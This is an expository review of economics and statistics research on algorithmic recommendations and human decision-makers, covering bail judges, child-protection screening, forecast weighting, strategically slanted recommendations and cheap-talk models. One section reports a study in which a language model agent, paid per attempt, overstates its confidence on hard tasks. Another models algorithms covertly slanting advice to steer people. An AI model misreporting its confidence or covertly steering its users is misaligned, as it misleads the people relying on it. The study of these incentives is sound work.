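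Strict and lenient judges are hard to compare, because a judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being better at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the judge's misconduct rate with the rate expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and disagrees only about how many to release, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A lower rate suggests that the judge's overrides draw on useful knowledge, while a higher rate suggests that they add error.

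As with refused loans, outcomes are missing for the people whom the algorithm would have released but the judges jailed. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could therefore be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

The court's shift system makes it possible to estimate these missing outcomes. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to what it would be if the whole group were free. For defendants below a given cut-off, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where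 no outcome is missing. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would release. They repeated this at other cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate the judges had chosen.

By this measure, 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and 10% do better. About 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Deciding by algorithm at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

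Angelova and colleagues also point out that releasing everyone would give a lower misconduct rate than the judges' rate, 14.7% against 15.9%. These rates are per released person, however. The judges released 83% of defendants, so they had about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, and releasing everyone would lead to about 15. But it would also let about 1,950 more people a year keep their liberty and, by the study's estimate, increase earnings and government benefits by $58 million.

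In Xu's model, a decider who shares the designer's aims cannot do worse than chance, because she recognises a useless signal and ignores it. But if the loan officer with the 50% threshold mistakes noise for an interview that is right 80% of the time, she can do worse than the algorithm. With the algorithm at 60%, and half of the interviews seeming good, she would be right 50 times in 100, compared with 60 under an override. Something similar seems to happen in court. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group and found that both overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They then predicted each group's decisions from the data the algorithm uses. The stronger judges made better decisions than those predicted for them, which suggests that they were using relevant private information, and the weaker judges made worse ones.

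The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, both weak predictors of risk. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race.

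Different aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court, do not seem to explain the weaker judges' results. The pattern was much the same when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and the figure was 91% when they weighted each offence by its social cost. Concern for racial fairness is also an unlikely explanation, because the better judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

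On these figures, a uniform ban on overrides would probably reduce misconduct in this city, since the harm done by most judges outweighs the good done by a few. But it would also lose the knowledge of the judges who improve on the algorithm. The 2.4 points do not quite measure the effect of a ban, because the comparison keeps each judge's release rate fixed, while a ban would impose the designer's cut-off, under which about 84% of defendants go free. That would jail some people whom lenient judges now release and free others whom strict judges now detain. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs liberty against crime.

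A court could instead let only judges with a good record override the algorithm. Records have some predictive value, since a judge predicted from the first half of the data to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to sort them reliably, so some good judges would lose the power to override and some poor ones would keep it. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance, and the only background difference was that former police officers were less likely to belong to the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues suggest two other options: teaching judges which private information matters, and building that information into the algorithm, which would leave judges with less reason to override it.

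The city's procedure may also limit what its judges could add. They generally decide from the written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasts under five minutes, and the judges rarely ask the defendant anything. The 90% figure is strong evidence about judges who work from a file, but weaker evidence about decision-makers who question the people they are assessing, as the Zhejiang loan officers do.

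### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The bail study compares judges with an algorithm that was working properly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied what happened in Allegheny County when a child-protection algorithm displayed the wrong scores. The tool, introduced in August 2016, uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. It gives hotline workers a score from 1 to 20, and a flag appears if the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more. Xu says flagged reports go forward automatically, but Fogliato and colleagues say a worker could still close one with a supervisor's approval.

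Because of a technical fault, some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's actual history. The researchers compared the score workers saw with the score they should have seen. Among 10,946 reports, the displayed score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, mostly by small amounts. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it.

Workers investigated reports with missing flags about as often as reports that did show a flag, and more often than they would have if they had followed the display. When the displayed score was too low, they were more likely to investigate than for other reports with the same correct score. Those investigations also led more often to services for the family or to the reopening of an earlier case, which suggests the extra attention was justified. Workers still paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, the share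 of investigations rose from 65% to 77% among reports that qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

The fault did not affect reports at random, so those with low displayed scores may have been riskier in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Some of what the workers knew was also not private in the sense relevant to Proposition 1. They had heard the call, unlike the algorithm, but they could also look up the correct records, which a working algorithm would have used. The study is therefore better evidence that people can catch a faulty score than that they have information missing from a sound one. It also lacks outcomes for the reports that workers closed, since nobody investigated them.

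Workers may have found it harder to resist errors in the other direction. They seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake, and those investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion, but the need to ask a supervisor may have discouraged workers from acting on what they knew. Fogliato and colleagues cite a similar natural experiment in Maryland, where people had miscalculated the sentences recommended to judges. In violent cases, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

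Workers' discretion also affected who was investigated. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. The smaller gap is an improvement only if the workers chose at least as well as the score would have, and the data on closed reports are not enough to determine whether they did.

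Many of the workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and still had the time and access to check the records. Fogliato and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would catch as many errors. If the skill comes from screening without the algorithm, it may become less common as staff with that experience leave.

### Knowing something and using it well

Even people who know something useful may combine it badly with an algorithm's prediction. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one common error naive advice-weighting. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and they use the same weights whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks.

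Suppose a shop manager always averages their own sales forecast with an algorithm's, and the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, the manager knows of a promotion that will add 40 units, and so predicts 140. The average is 120, which is 20 too low because the manager gave the algorithm too much weight. For the second, the manager has no extra information and guesses 80, while the algorithm's 100 is correct. The average is 90, which is 10 too low because the manager gave the algorithm too little weight. Requiring the manager to give the algorithm more weight would reduce the second error but increase the first.

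Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. A third experiment reduced error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. These were online forecasting tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom or a bank. But they show that some of the loss from human discretion can be avoided without taking the decision away from people, since a list of the algorithm's inputs is easy to provide.

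*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* goes further by having the designer ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it does not use, rather than asking them for a forecast. The manager would answer 40 for the first product and 0 for the second, and the algorithm would arrive at the right figure for both. The paper proves that, when human judgement contains random error, asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. Someone who gives a full forecast also has to estimate what the algorithm already handles well, which adds error.

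A designer who asks the decider for adjustments can keep the final say and still use much of what the decider knows. Xu's model leaves out this option, which works best when the designer and the decider want the same thing, as they presumably do when forecasting sales. A loan officer who wants fewer loans than the company does could report a larger downward adjustment than the interview justified, so the company would have to work out how much of each answer to believe.

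## Steering a person through slanted recommendations

A designer who leaves the final decision to a loan officer still chooses the recommendation she sees. If the officer is too cautious, the designer can report applicants as safer than they are, so that she still makes the decision the designer wanted. Xu and Dean work out how much a designer can achieve this way. In their model, recommendations and decisions are numbers between 0 and 1, such as the probability of repayment that a loan officer acts on. Every case has an ideal decision, which the algorithm can calculate without error. The designer tries to bring the final decision as close to that ideal as possible.

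### A decider with a fixed rule

Xu and Dean start with the unaware decider, who applies a fixed rule to the recommendation and to the few features of the case that they notice. One version of the rule comes from psychological research on how people distort probabilities. Written in odds, it is

decision odds = δ × (recommended odds)^γ

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The number δ measures the decider's leniency and can differ between groups of people. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the decider responds to differences between recommendations.

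Suppose δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, so that a loan manager takes the square root of the odds. When the algorithm truthfully reports a 0.8 chance of repayment, the manager turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1 and acts as if the chance were 0.67, which is too conservative for the company. For the manager to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

If the decider favours one group, the algorithm has to slant its recommendations differently for each group. In Xu and Dean's second example, a judge deciding on pretrial release notices only the defendant's sex and is more lenient towards women. A woman and a man should both receive a decision of 0.4, where higher numbers are more favourable. The algorithm gets the judge to make that decision by reporting 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

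The designer has full control if, for every case, some recommendation produces the ideal decision. The decider must therefore be able to reach that decision for a person with those visible features. A decider who follows the odds rule always can, because reports between 0 and 1 can produce any decision between 0 and 1. Other deciders have a narrower range. The designer can still control a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder if a harsh sentence is always ideal for murder. But if the ideal is 0.8 for some defendant and the judge never goes above 0.6 for people with the same visible features, no recommendation will produce the ideal decision.

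The designer also has to know the decider's rule, and past decisions can reveal it. Suppose the manager notices the same things about two applicants, receives truthful recommendations of 0.5 and 0.8, and acts on 0.5 and 0.67. Logarithms turn the odds rule into a straight line:

log(decision odds) = log δ + γ × log(recommended odds)

Two points determine a line, so these two cases are enough to find both parameters. Even odds led to even odds, so δ is 1, and 4 to 1 led to 2 to 1, so γ is 0.5. Xu and Dean prove that two cases that look the same to the person but get different recommendations are enough in general, provided the visible features vary enough across the whole data set to separate their effects. The designer can get such cases without false reports, because an algorithm that reads credit histories will give different scores to two applicants who look identical to a manager who notices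 only their gender. A trial period with honest recommendations can therefore give the designer everything needed to slant later ones.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the form of the rule and that the manager applies it consistently. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a designer who must learn through repeated interactions how much people underweight an algorithm's evidence. Regret is the designer's total shortfall compared with someone who knew the bias from the start. With the best method, it grows only in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of interactions. That quantity is about 1.9 after a thousand interactions and 2.6 after a million, so most of the shortfall comes early.

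Steering a person's decision is harder when she may also get advice elsewhere. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who wants to move a person's decision to a target, when that person may also consult her own AI. She assumes every recommendation is honest and weights it by how reliable she thinks it is. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 0.5 and gives the adviser's figure the same weight as her own. An adviser who wants a decision of 0.6 should report 0.7. But if she also consults her AI, which reports 0.5, and weights all three figures equally, she ends up at 0.57. Reporting 0.8 would bring her to 0.6 in that case, but to 0.65 if she doesn't consult the AI. The adviser has to choose a figure before knowing whether she will, so he can't be sure of hitting the target.

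### When the decider knows something too

Xu and Dean assume that the person deciding has no private information, so full control can only improve decisions by the designer's standard. They present their results as the fundamental limit of what recommendations can do.

Suppose an algorithm makes an estimate *m* and reports a figure *n* to an officer, who makes the final decision. The officer has a constant bias *B* but has also learned something useful. Its effect on the right answer, *U*, is positive in some cases, negative in others and zero on average.

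final decision = *n* + *B* + *U*

ideal decision = *m* + *U*

Suppose the officer's bias is 0.10 and the standard deviation of *U* is 0.15. The algorithm's estimate for an applicant is 0.60, but the officer learns of a new contract that makes the true figure 0.75. If the algorithm reports its estimate truthfully, she acts on 0.85. If it reports 0.50 instead, her bias and her knowledge of the contract bring her to 0.75. If the designer fixes the decision at the algorithm's estimate, it stays at 0.60 and the contract has no effect.

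The table gives the average squared distance from the ideal decision. The last column is for the case where *U* is noise that the officer mistakes for knowledge, so the ideal decision is just *m*.

| Policy | Final decision | Loss if *U* is real information | Loss if *U* is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful advice | *m* + *B* + *U* | *B*² = 0.0100 | 0.0325 |
| Correcting only the bias | *m* + *U* | 0 | 0.0225 |
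| Full control | *m* | variance of *U* = 0.0225 | 0 |

When the information is real, full control loses more than twice as much as leaving the bias alone, and it does worse than truthful advice whenever the standard deviation of *U* exceeds the bias. When the information is noise, full control is the best of the three.

In this illustration, only an override gives the designer full control, because the designer does not know *U*, and *U* affects the decision whatever figure the algorithm reports. The advantage of a slanted recommendation over an override is that it can remove the bias and keep what the officer knows. The slant helps only if it is less than twice the bias. If the bias is 0.10, a designer who subtracts 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15 in the other direction and does worse than by telling the truth.

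The designer could set the size of the slant by averaging the officer's past departures from truthful recommendations. This average equals *B* if *U* averages zero, but the designer cannot tell whether it does from the decisions alone. Suppose an officer acts on figures 0.10 above the algorithm's for applicants from her home town. Her past decisions look the same whether she favours these applicants or knows that they are on average 0.10 safer than the algorithm estimates. Subtracting 0.10 from the reports would remove a loss of 0.01 in the first case and create an equal loss in the second. Repayment records could help the designer tell which case applies, but they exist only for applicants who got a loan.

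The manager who was told 0.8 but acted as if the probability were 0.67 poses the same problem. He may underweight high probabilities, or he may have noticed that only two-thirds of applicants with that score repay at his branch. In the second case his decisions were already right, and reporting 0.94 would make him lend too freely. Xu and Dean write that separating bias from information is difficult in general and requires assumptions about what deciders could know and want. They also suggest that the algorithm could prompt deciders for their private information.

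### A decider who suspects the slant

The fixed rule also assumes that the decider never realizes the recommendations are slanted. Xu and Dean drop this assumption in a game where the two sides take turns adjusting, each considering only the current round. The decider now reads probabilities correctly but knowingly pursues a different goal.

Suppose a manager wants to act on double the true odds, and an applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying. The algorithm has to be truthful in the first round.

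| Round | Who adjusts | Report for this applicant | What the manager does to the reported odds | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | 0.50 | Doubles them | 0.67 |
| 2 | Designer | 0.33 | Doubles them | 0.50 |
| 3 | Manager | 0.33 | Multiplies them by 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Designer | 0.20 | Multiplies them by 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Manager | 0.20 | Multiplies them by 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Designer | 0.11 | Multiplies them by 8 | 0.50 |

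Whoever adjusted last gets the decision they want, but the reports fall towards zero for everyone who is not certain to repay. By round 20, the algorithm reports about 0.1% for this applicant and 0.4% for one whose true chance of repaying is 0.8, so a screen that shows whole percentages would display 0% for both. In the limit, the algorithm reports 0 for everyone except applicants certain to repay, and the manager gives the highest decision to everyone with a report above 0. The designer then has no control over the decisions, and the manager can't distinguish between applicants who might default.

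Two sides that think ahead would skip these rounds and settle into an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither side could improve on by changing its own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analysed this problem for an informed sender and a receiver who makes the decision. The sender's messages are "cheap talk", meaning that sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check them. In equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. Xu and Dean adapt it to an algorithm and a strategic decider.

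Exact reports would not be believable because the designer would always want to shade them. If each report revealed *m*, the decider would act on *m* plus the preference gap, and the designer would gain by reporting slightly less. Coarse intervals are believable because reporting the next one down would move the decision a long way, usually further than the designer wants. Xu and Dean point out that recommendations often come as ranges in practice, although there are many other reasons to report a range.

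The maximum number of intervals never rises as the preference gap widens. Xu and Dean mistakenly write that it is "nondecreasing" in the gap, which would mean it never falls. This contradicts their next sentence, which links more informative equilibria to closer objectives. Sobel and Crawford likewise find that the receiver does better when preferences become more similar, provided the two sides coordinate on the most informative equilibrium.

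### What the intervals cost

In the standard example, *m* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the decision can be any number. The designer wants a decision of *m*, the decider wants *m* + 0.05, and each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their target.

A decider who learns only that *m* lies in a certain interval chooses the midpoint plus 0.05. At the boundary between two intervals, the designer has to be equally happy with either decision, or it would misreport cases near the boundary. This condition makes each interval shorter than the one below it by four times the gap, here 0.2. Three intervals fit:

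| *m* lies between | Length | Decider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.317 |
| 0.533 and 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 0.867 and 1 | 0.133 | 0.983 |

A fourth interval would need a negative length. Reports of high values are the most precise because the designer wants lower decisions than the decider does. Reporting a high value goes against the designer's interest, so the decider has more reason to believe it.

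For other gaps, *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the thresholds from Sobel and Crawford's model. The most informative equilibrium has *N* intervals if the gap is at least 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)) but smaller than 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). Three intervals therefore require a gap between about 0.042 and 0.083. If the gap is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval and the recommendation carries no information.

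With a gap of 0.05, the losses are as follows:

| Arrangement | Decider's loss | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful disclosure | 0 | 0.0025 |
| The algorithm decides | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Strategic advice, three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Strategic advice, no information | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |

Strategic advice is worse for both sides than either truthful disclosure or letting the algorithm decide. The decider still adds 0.05 on average, so the designer has not corrected the bias, and the decisions are less precise. Compared with truthful disclosure, strategic advice adds 0.0159 to society's loss whether society wants *m*, *m* + 0.05 or *m* plus any other constant, so this comparison does not depend on which side's target is right.

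The last row is also an equilibrium. If the decider expects the recommendations to contain no information, she ignores them, so the designer has no reason to make them informative. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts the risk of ending up in such an equilibrium as a drawback of communication that disappears if the better-informed party makes the decision.

While the decider suspects nothing, the designer can do much better. It reports every case 0.05 too low, the decider adds 0.05, and the outcome is what the algorithm would have chosen, although she remains formally answerable for the decision. But the designer gains only 0.0025 over honest advice, and if the decider discovers the slant and the two sides then settle on three intervals, it ends up 0.0159 worse off than with honest advice. On these numbers, covert slanting beats honest advice only if the chance that the decider sees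 through it is below about 14%.

A designer who could commit to a reporting rule before seeing any case would choose honesty here. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) shows that, with squared losses, the biased party's expected loss is the variance in the state that the decider still can't predict, plus the square of the gap between the two parties' preferred decisions. Reporting can change only the variance, and full disclosure reduces it to zero.

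A promise alone would not achieve this, because if the decider believed it, the designer could slant its reports and cut its own loss from 0.0025 to zero. The decider can work this out, so she needs something more reliable than the designer's word, such as an auditor with access to the algorithm or a law against altering its estimates. Such a law would benefit the designer, even though it removes an option.

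### Handing over the decision

If nobody can make truthful advice credible, the decider could also give up the final say. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares keeping the final say with delegating it, for a principal who starts with authority and a better-informed agent with different aims. The principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, the decider is the principal and the algorithm's side is the agent.

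| Preference gap | Most intervals possible | Decider's loss with strategic advice | Decider's loss if the algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

When the gap in preferences is small, the decider loses far more from vague advice than from letting someone else's preferences prevail. Keeping the final say becomes worthwhile only when the gap reaches about 0.29, and by then the recommendations are already useless. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decider worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the common proposal that an algorithm should decide while a person can reject its choice, at least where the person knows nothing the algorithm doesn't.

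Private information changes the comparison, as it does in Xu's delegation rule. Suppose the decider also knows *U* from the earlier illustration, both sides want the decision to reflect it, and it is unrelated to *m*. The intervals stay the same, and the decider still loses 0.0159 if she keeps the final say and receives strategic advice. If the algorithm decides, she loses 0.0250, of which 0.0025 comes from the gap and 0.0225 from nobody using her information. She should therefore keep the final say. The designer should also want her to keep it, because the designer loses 0.0184 if she decides and 0.0225 if the algorithm does. With a gap of 0.05, the decider prefers to keep the final say once the standard deviation of *U* exceeds about 0.12.

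These results also assume that decisions can take any value. *Optimally Biased Expertise* explains that in the uniform, squared-loss case, any misalignment makes the principal want to override the agent's recommendation. With only two actions, a small misalignment may make no difference. Suppose the designer wants to approve applicants whose chance of repayment is at least 0.50, while the decider wants to approve those whose chance is at least 0.45. Chances are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm reports only "approve" or "refuse".

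The decider knows that the designer's threshold is stricter than hers. When she receives "refuse", the average chance among these applicants is 0.25, well below her own threshold, so she refuses. When she receives "approve", the average is 0.75, so she approves. She follows all the recommendations even though she knows they are slanted, and the designer always gets the decision it wants. The same would happen with any decider whose threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

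The designer steers the decider here by leaving out the applicant's estimated chance. If the algorithm displayed it alongside the recommendation, the decider would approve the one applicant in 20 whose chance falls between 0.45 and 0.50. Requiring truthful recommendations would therefore not end steering if designers could still choose how little to report.

### When an AI reports its own confidence

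An AI agent often states how likely it is to succeed at a task, and the user relies on this figure to decide whether to delegate it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses what happens if the agent's objective is to earn fees. A user can do each task herself, which is costly but always works, or pay the agent a smaller fee for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. She does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic, and she sees how it performs only on tasks she delegates.

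In the two-period version of this game, there is no equilibrium in which agents report honestly and their reports matter. If every agent were honest, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then overstate its confidence because it would face no penalty. Reputation only partly limits this. A sufficiently patient agent overstates its chances some of the time if one failure would destroy the user's trust, and every time if its reputation would survive a failure.

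Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, which was 85% for easy tasks and 15% for hard ones. Any false report therefore came from the incentives, not from the model misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always claim high confidence, the model did so on about 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have claimed high confidence less often than predicted because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate, so a model that predicted its user better might mislead her more.

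The incentives also affected answers to real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Without the game, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. Its average confidence had been 28.5 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and the game cut that gap to 13.9 points. This change matters more than the other two to a user deciding which answers to trust.

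To estimate the effect on welfare, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's reporting rule from the first experiment with users whose responses they calculated. A naive user takes each report at face value. An informed user knows the rule, has correct beliefs about the agents she faces, and responds as well as possible. On average, misreporting makes the naive user lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. The informed user's loss is 71% as large, or about 48% of the possible gains, so knowing the rule recovers about 20% of those gains.

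An example shows why knowing the rule recovers so little. Suppose a strategic agent faces 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. At the measured rates, it reports high confidence on about 49 of the easy ones and 28 of the hard ones. Roughly 46 of these 77 attempts would succeed, just under 60%, and in the experiment delegation benefits the user only above 60%. A user who trusts the reports delegates all 77 tasks and ends up slightly worse off than if she had no agent. A user who knows the rule does everything herself. She avoids that loss, but because she cannot tell the 49 easy tasks from the 28 hard ones, she also gives up the agent's help on the easy ones, which it would probably have done well.

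If the informed user is also right about how many agents are honest and how many are able, knowing the rule never hurts her, and she never does worse than she would working alone. If she is wrong about those shares, knowing the rule can hurt her. In one of the paper's examples, she believes that half the agents are honest and half are able, when in fact all are strategic and able. She stops delegating after a failure or a report of low confidence, although the agent would have done good work. The naive user keeps delegating whenever the agent reports high confidence and earns about 6% more in the second round. When every agent is strategic, the naive user does better on average than an informed but mistaken one if more than 73% of agents are able. If fewer than 64% are able, the naive user would do better with no agent.

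The welfare figures are less well supported than the finding that the model misreports. The users are formulas, not people, the second round assumes that strategic agents always claim high confidence, and one model supplied all the reports. The calculation also applies a rule measured on a high-ability agent to low-ability ones. In a smaller test, the model overstated its confidence less often when it played a low-ability agent, which would reduce the losses somewhat. The wording of the question also changed how often the model overstated its confidence.

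Since warning users recovers less than a third of the loss, changing what the agent earns looks more promising. Paying it only for successes would not be enough, because it would still gain from a 15% chance of a fee. If it also had to pay a penalty for each failure, its expected earnings on a hard task would be 0.15 of the fee minus 0.85 of the penalty. In a single round, a penalty above about 18% of the fee would therefore make overstating its confidence unprofitable. On easy tasks, the agent would still gain by reporting truthfully unless the penalty were more than five times the fee.

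## People who follow too much, count evidence twice or try less

An honest recommendation can also lead to worse decisions. The designers in the previous section chose their reports to bring about a particular decision. But even if a designer only wants to help, reports truthfully, and agrees with the decider about how bad each error is, the recommendation can change whom people blame for a mistake, how the decider combines evidence, and how hard she works.

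### The cost of being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess model a decider who loses more from an error if she made it against the recommendation. Take a judge who must release or jail a defendant with a probability *p* of committing a crime before trial. Jailing him needlessly costs *a*, and a crime after release costs *b*. If the algorithm recommended jail, the judge adds an extra cost *c* to a release that goes wrong. She expects to lose *p*(*b* + *c*) by releasing him and (1 − *p*)*a* by jailing him, so she releases him only if

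*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

With costs of 1, 3 and 2, the judge's threshold falls from 25% to about 17%, as described earlier. She may also learn something about the defendant from the recommendation, which changes *p*, but the extra cost moves her threshold even if she learns nothing.

One source of the extra penalty is the threat of an audit or a lawsuit. This threat is often lopsided, because a preventable death or crime attracts more attention than a needless medical test or night in jail. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the judge compares each outcome with what following the recommendation would have brought, and counts losses double, she jails everyone above 14% risk after a recommendation to jail, but only those above 40% after a recommendation to release.

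The shift in the judge's cut-off can make her private information useless. Imagine 100 defendants whom the algorithm puts at 40% risk. In the hearing, the judge hears something reassuring about 80% of those who would stay out of trouble and 30% of those who would commit a crime. This gives her 60 reassuring cases, with a risk of 20%, and 40 worrying ones, with a risk of 70%. At her usual cut-off of 25%, she releases the 60 and jails the 40. Twelve of those released commit crimes, and 12 of those jailed would have stayed out of trouble. If each crime counts as 3 and each needless jailing as 1, the social loss is 12 × 3 + 12 × 1 = 48. After a recommendation to jail, her cut-off is 17%, so she jails all 100 whatever she hears, and the loss is 60.

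The designer can sometimes help by withholding the recommendation. If another 100 defendants at 80% risk are added, the judge should jail them all, including the 20 who are harmless, because even a reassuring hearing leaves their risk at 60%. Recommending jail for both groups gives a total loss of 80. If the algorithm recommends jail only for the second group, and the judge knows that no recommendation means a defendant is in the first, she again releases the 60 in the first group whose hearings are reassuring, and the total falls to 68. Switching the algorithm off would not achieve this, because she could not tell the groups apart. A reassuring hearing would leave an average risk of 36%, and she would jail all 200.

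McLaughlin and Spiess prove that an algorithm with a "no recommendation" option can always do at least as well as the better of the human alone and the algorithm alone. If the algorithm never makes a recommendation, the human's own decisions stand. If it always recommends its own best choice, disagreement does no harm, because the human departs from the recommendation only when confident enough to accept the extra penalty. The designer can pick whichever of these does better, and a mixture may beat both. The proof assumes that silence carries no extra penalty, which may not hold if a judge's critics treat silence as a warning.

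The best recommendation also differs from the decision the algorithm should make on its own. In one example, the human and the algorithm have equally informative, independent evidence. With the judge's costs, an algorithm deciding alone should choose the cautious option above 25% risk. If it instead advises someone who feels no extra cost, it should recommend caution only above 50%, because splitting the cases evenly tells her the most about its evidence. If she feels an extra cost after a cautious recommendation, the threshold should be higher still, so that she receives such recommendations less often.

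If the judge already sees the risk score, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort her choice. But she may take the score itself as a recommendation. In that case, the designer can hide scores close to the decision threshold, where the exact number matters least to the right choice.

Some institutions penalize people for disagreeing with an algorithm even when they are right, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. If a judge always faced a penalty of 2 units for departing from a recommendation to jail, twice her loss from a needless jailing, she would jail a defendant she knew to be harmless. A penalty that applies only to errors never has this effect, because someone who is certain of the right decision doesn't expect to incur it.

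### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions. Judges there could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) if the predicted risk was low or moderate, but it kept the same method of calculating risk.

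High-risk cases received no such recommendation, so Albright used them as a comparison group. Relative to these cases, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also compared cases on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. For the moderate-risk cases closest to the boundary, the rise was around 40%.

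These figures could overstate the effect of the recommendations, because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions. A judge who had previously ignored them might have reacted to the risk level rather than the recommendation. Albright checked how common this was by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk label changes but the recommendation does not, so a jump in decisions there shows that judges are using the label. The comparison suggests that judges used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

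Albright then looked at defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no prior convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, so requiring judges to consider the prediction should have changed little. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The April 2025 version of the paper attributes the effect to liability. If a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In the current abstract, Albright says more broadly that the recommendations change the downsides of certain decisions. The broader wording seems wise, because judges may also have taken the recommendations as a statement of what the state wanted and followed them for that reason, which would produce much the same rise in lenient decisions.

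### Whether cover from blame is a benefit

In the earlier example, a recommendation to jail gave the judge a new fear, but Kentucky's recommendations may have removed an existing one. A judge who adds 2 units of dread to every release that goes wrong will jail people above 17% risk, although society would want a cut-off of 25%. If a recommendation to release removes that dread, she will use society's cut-off.

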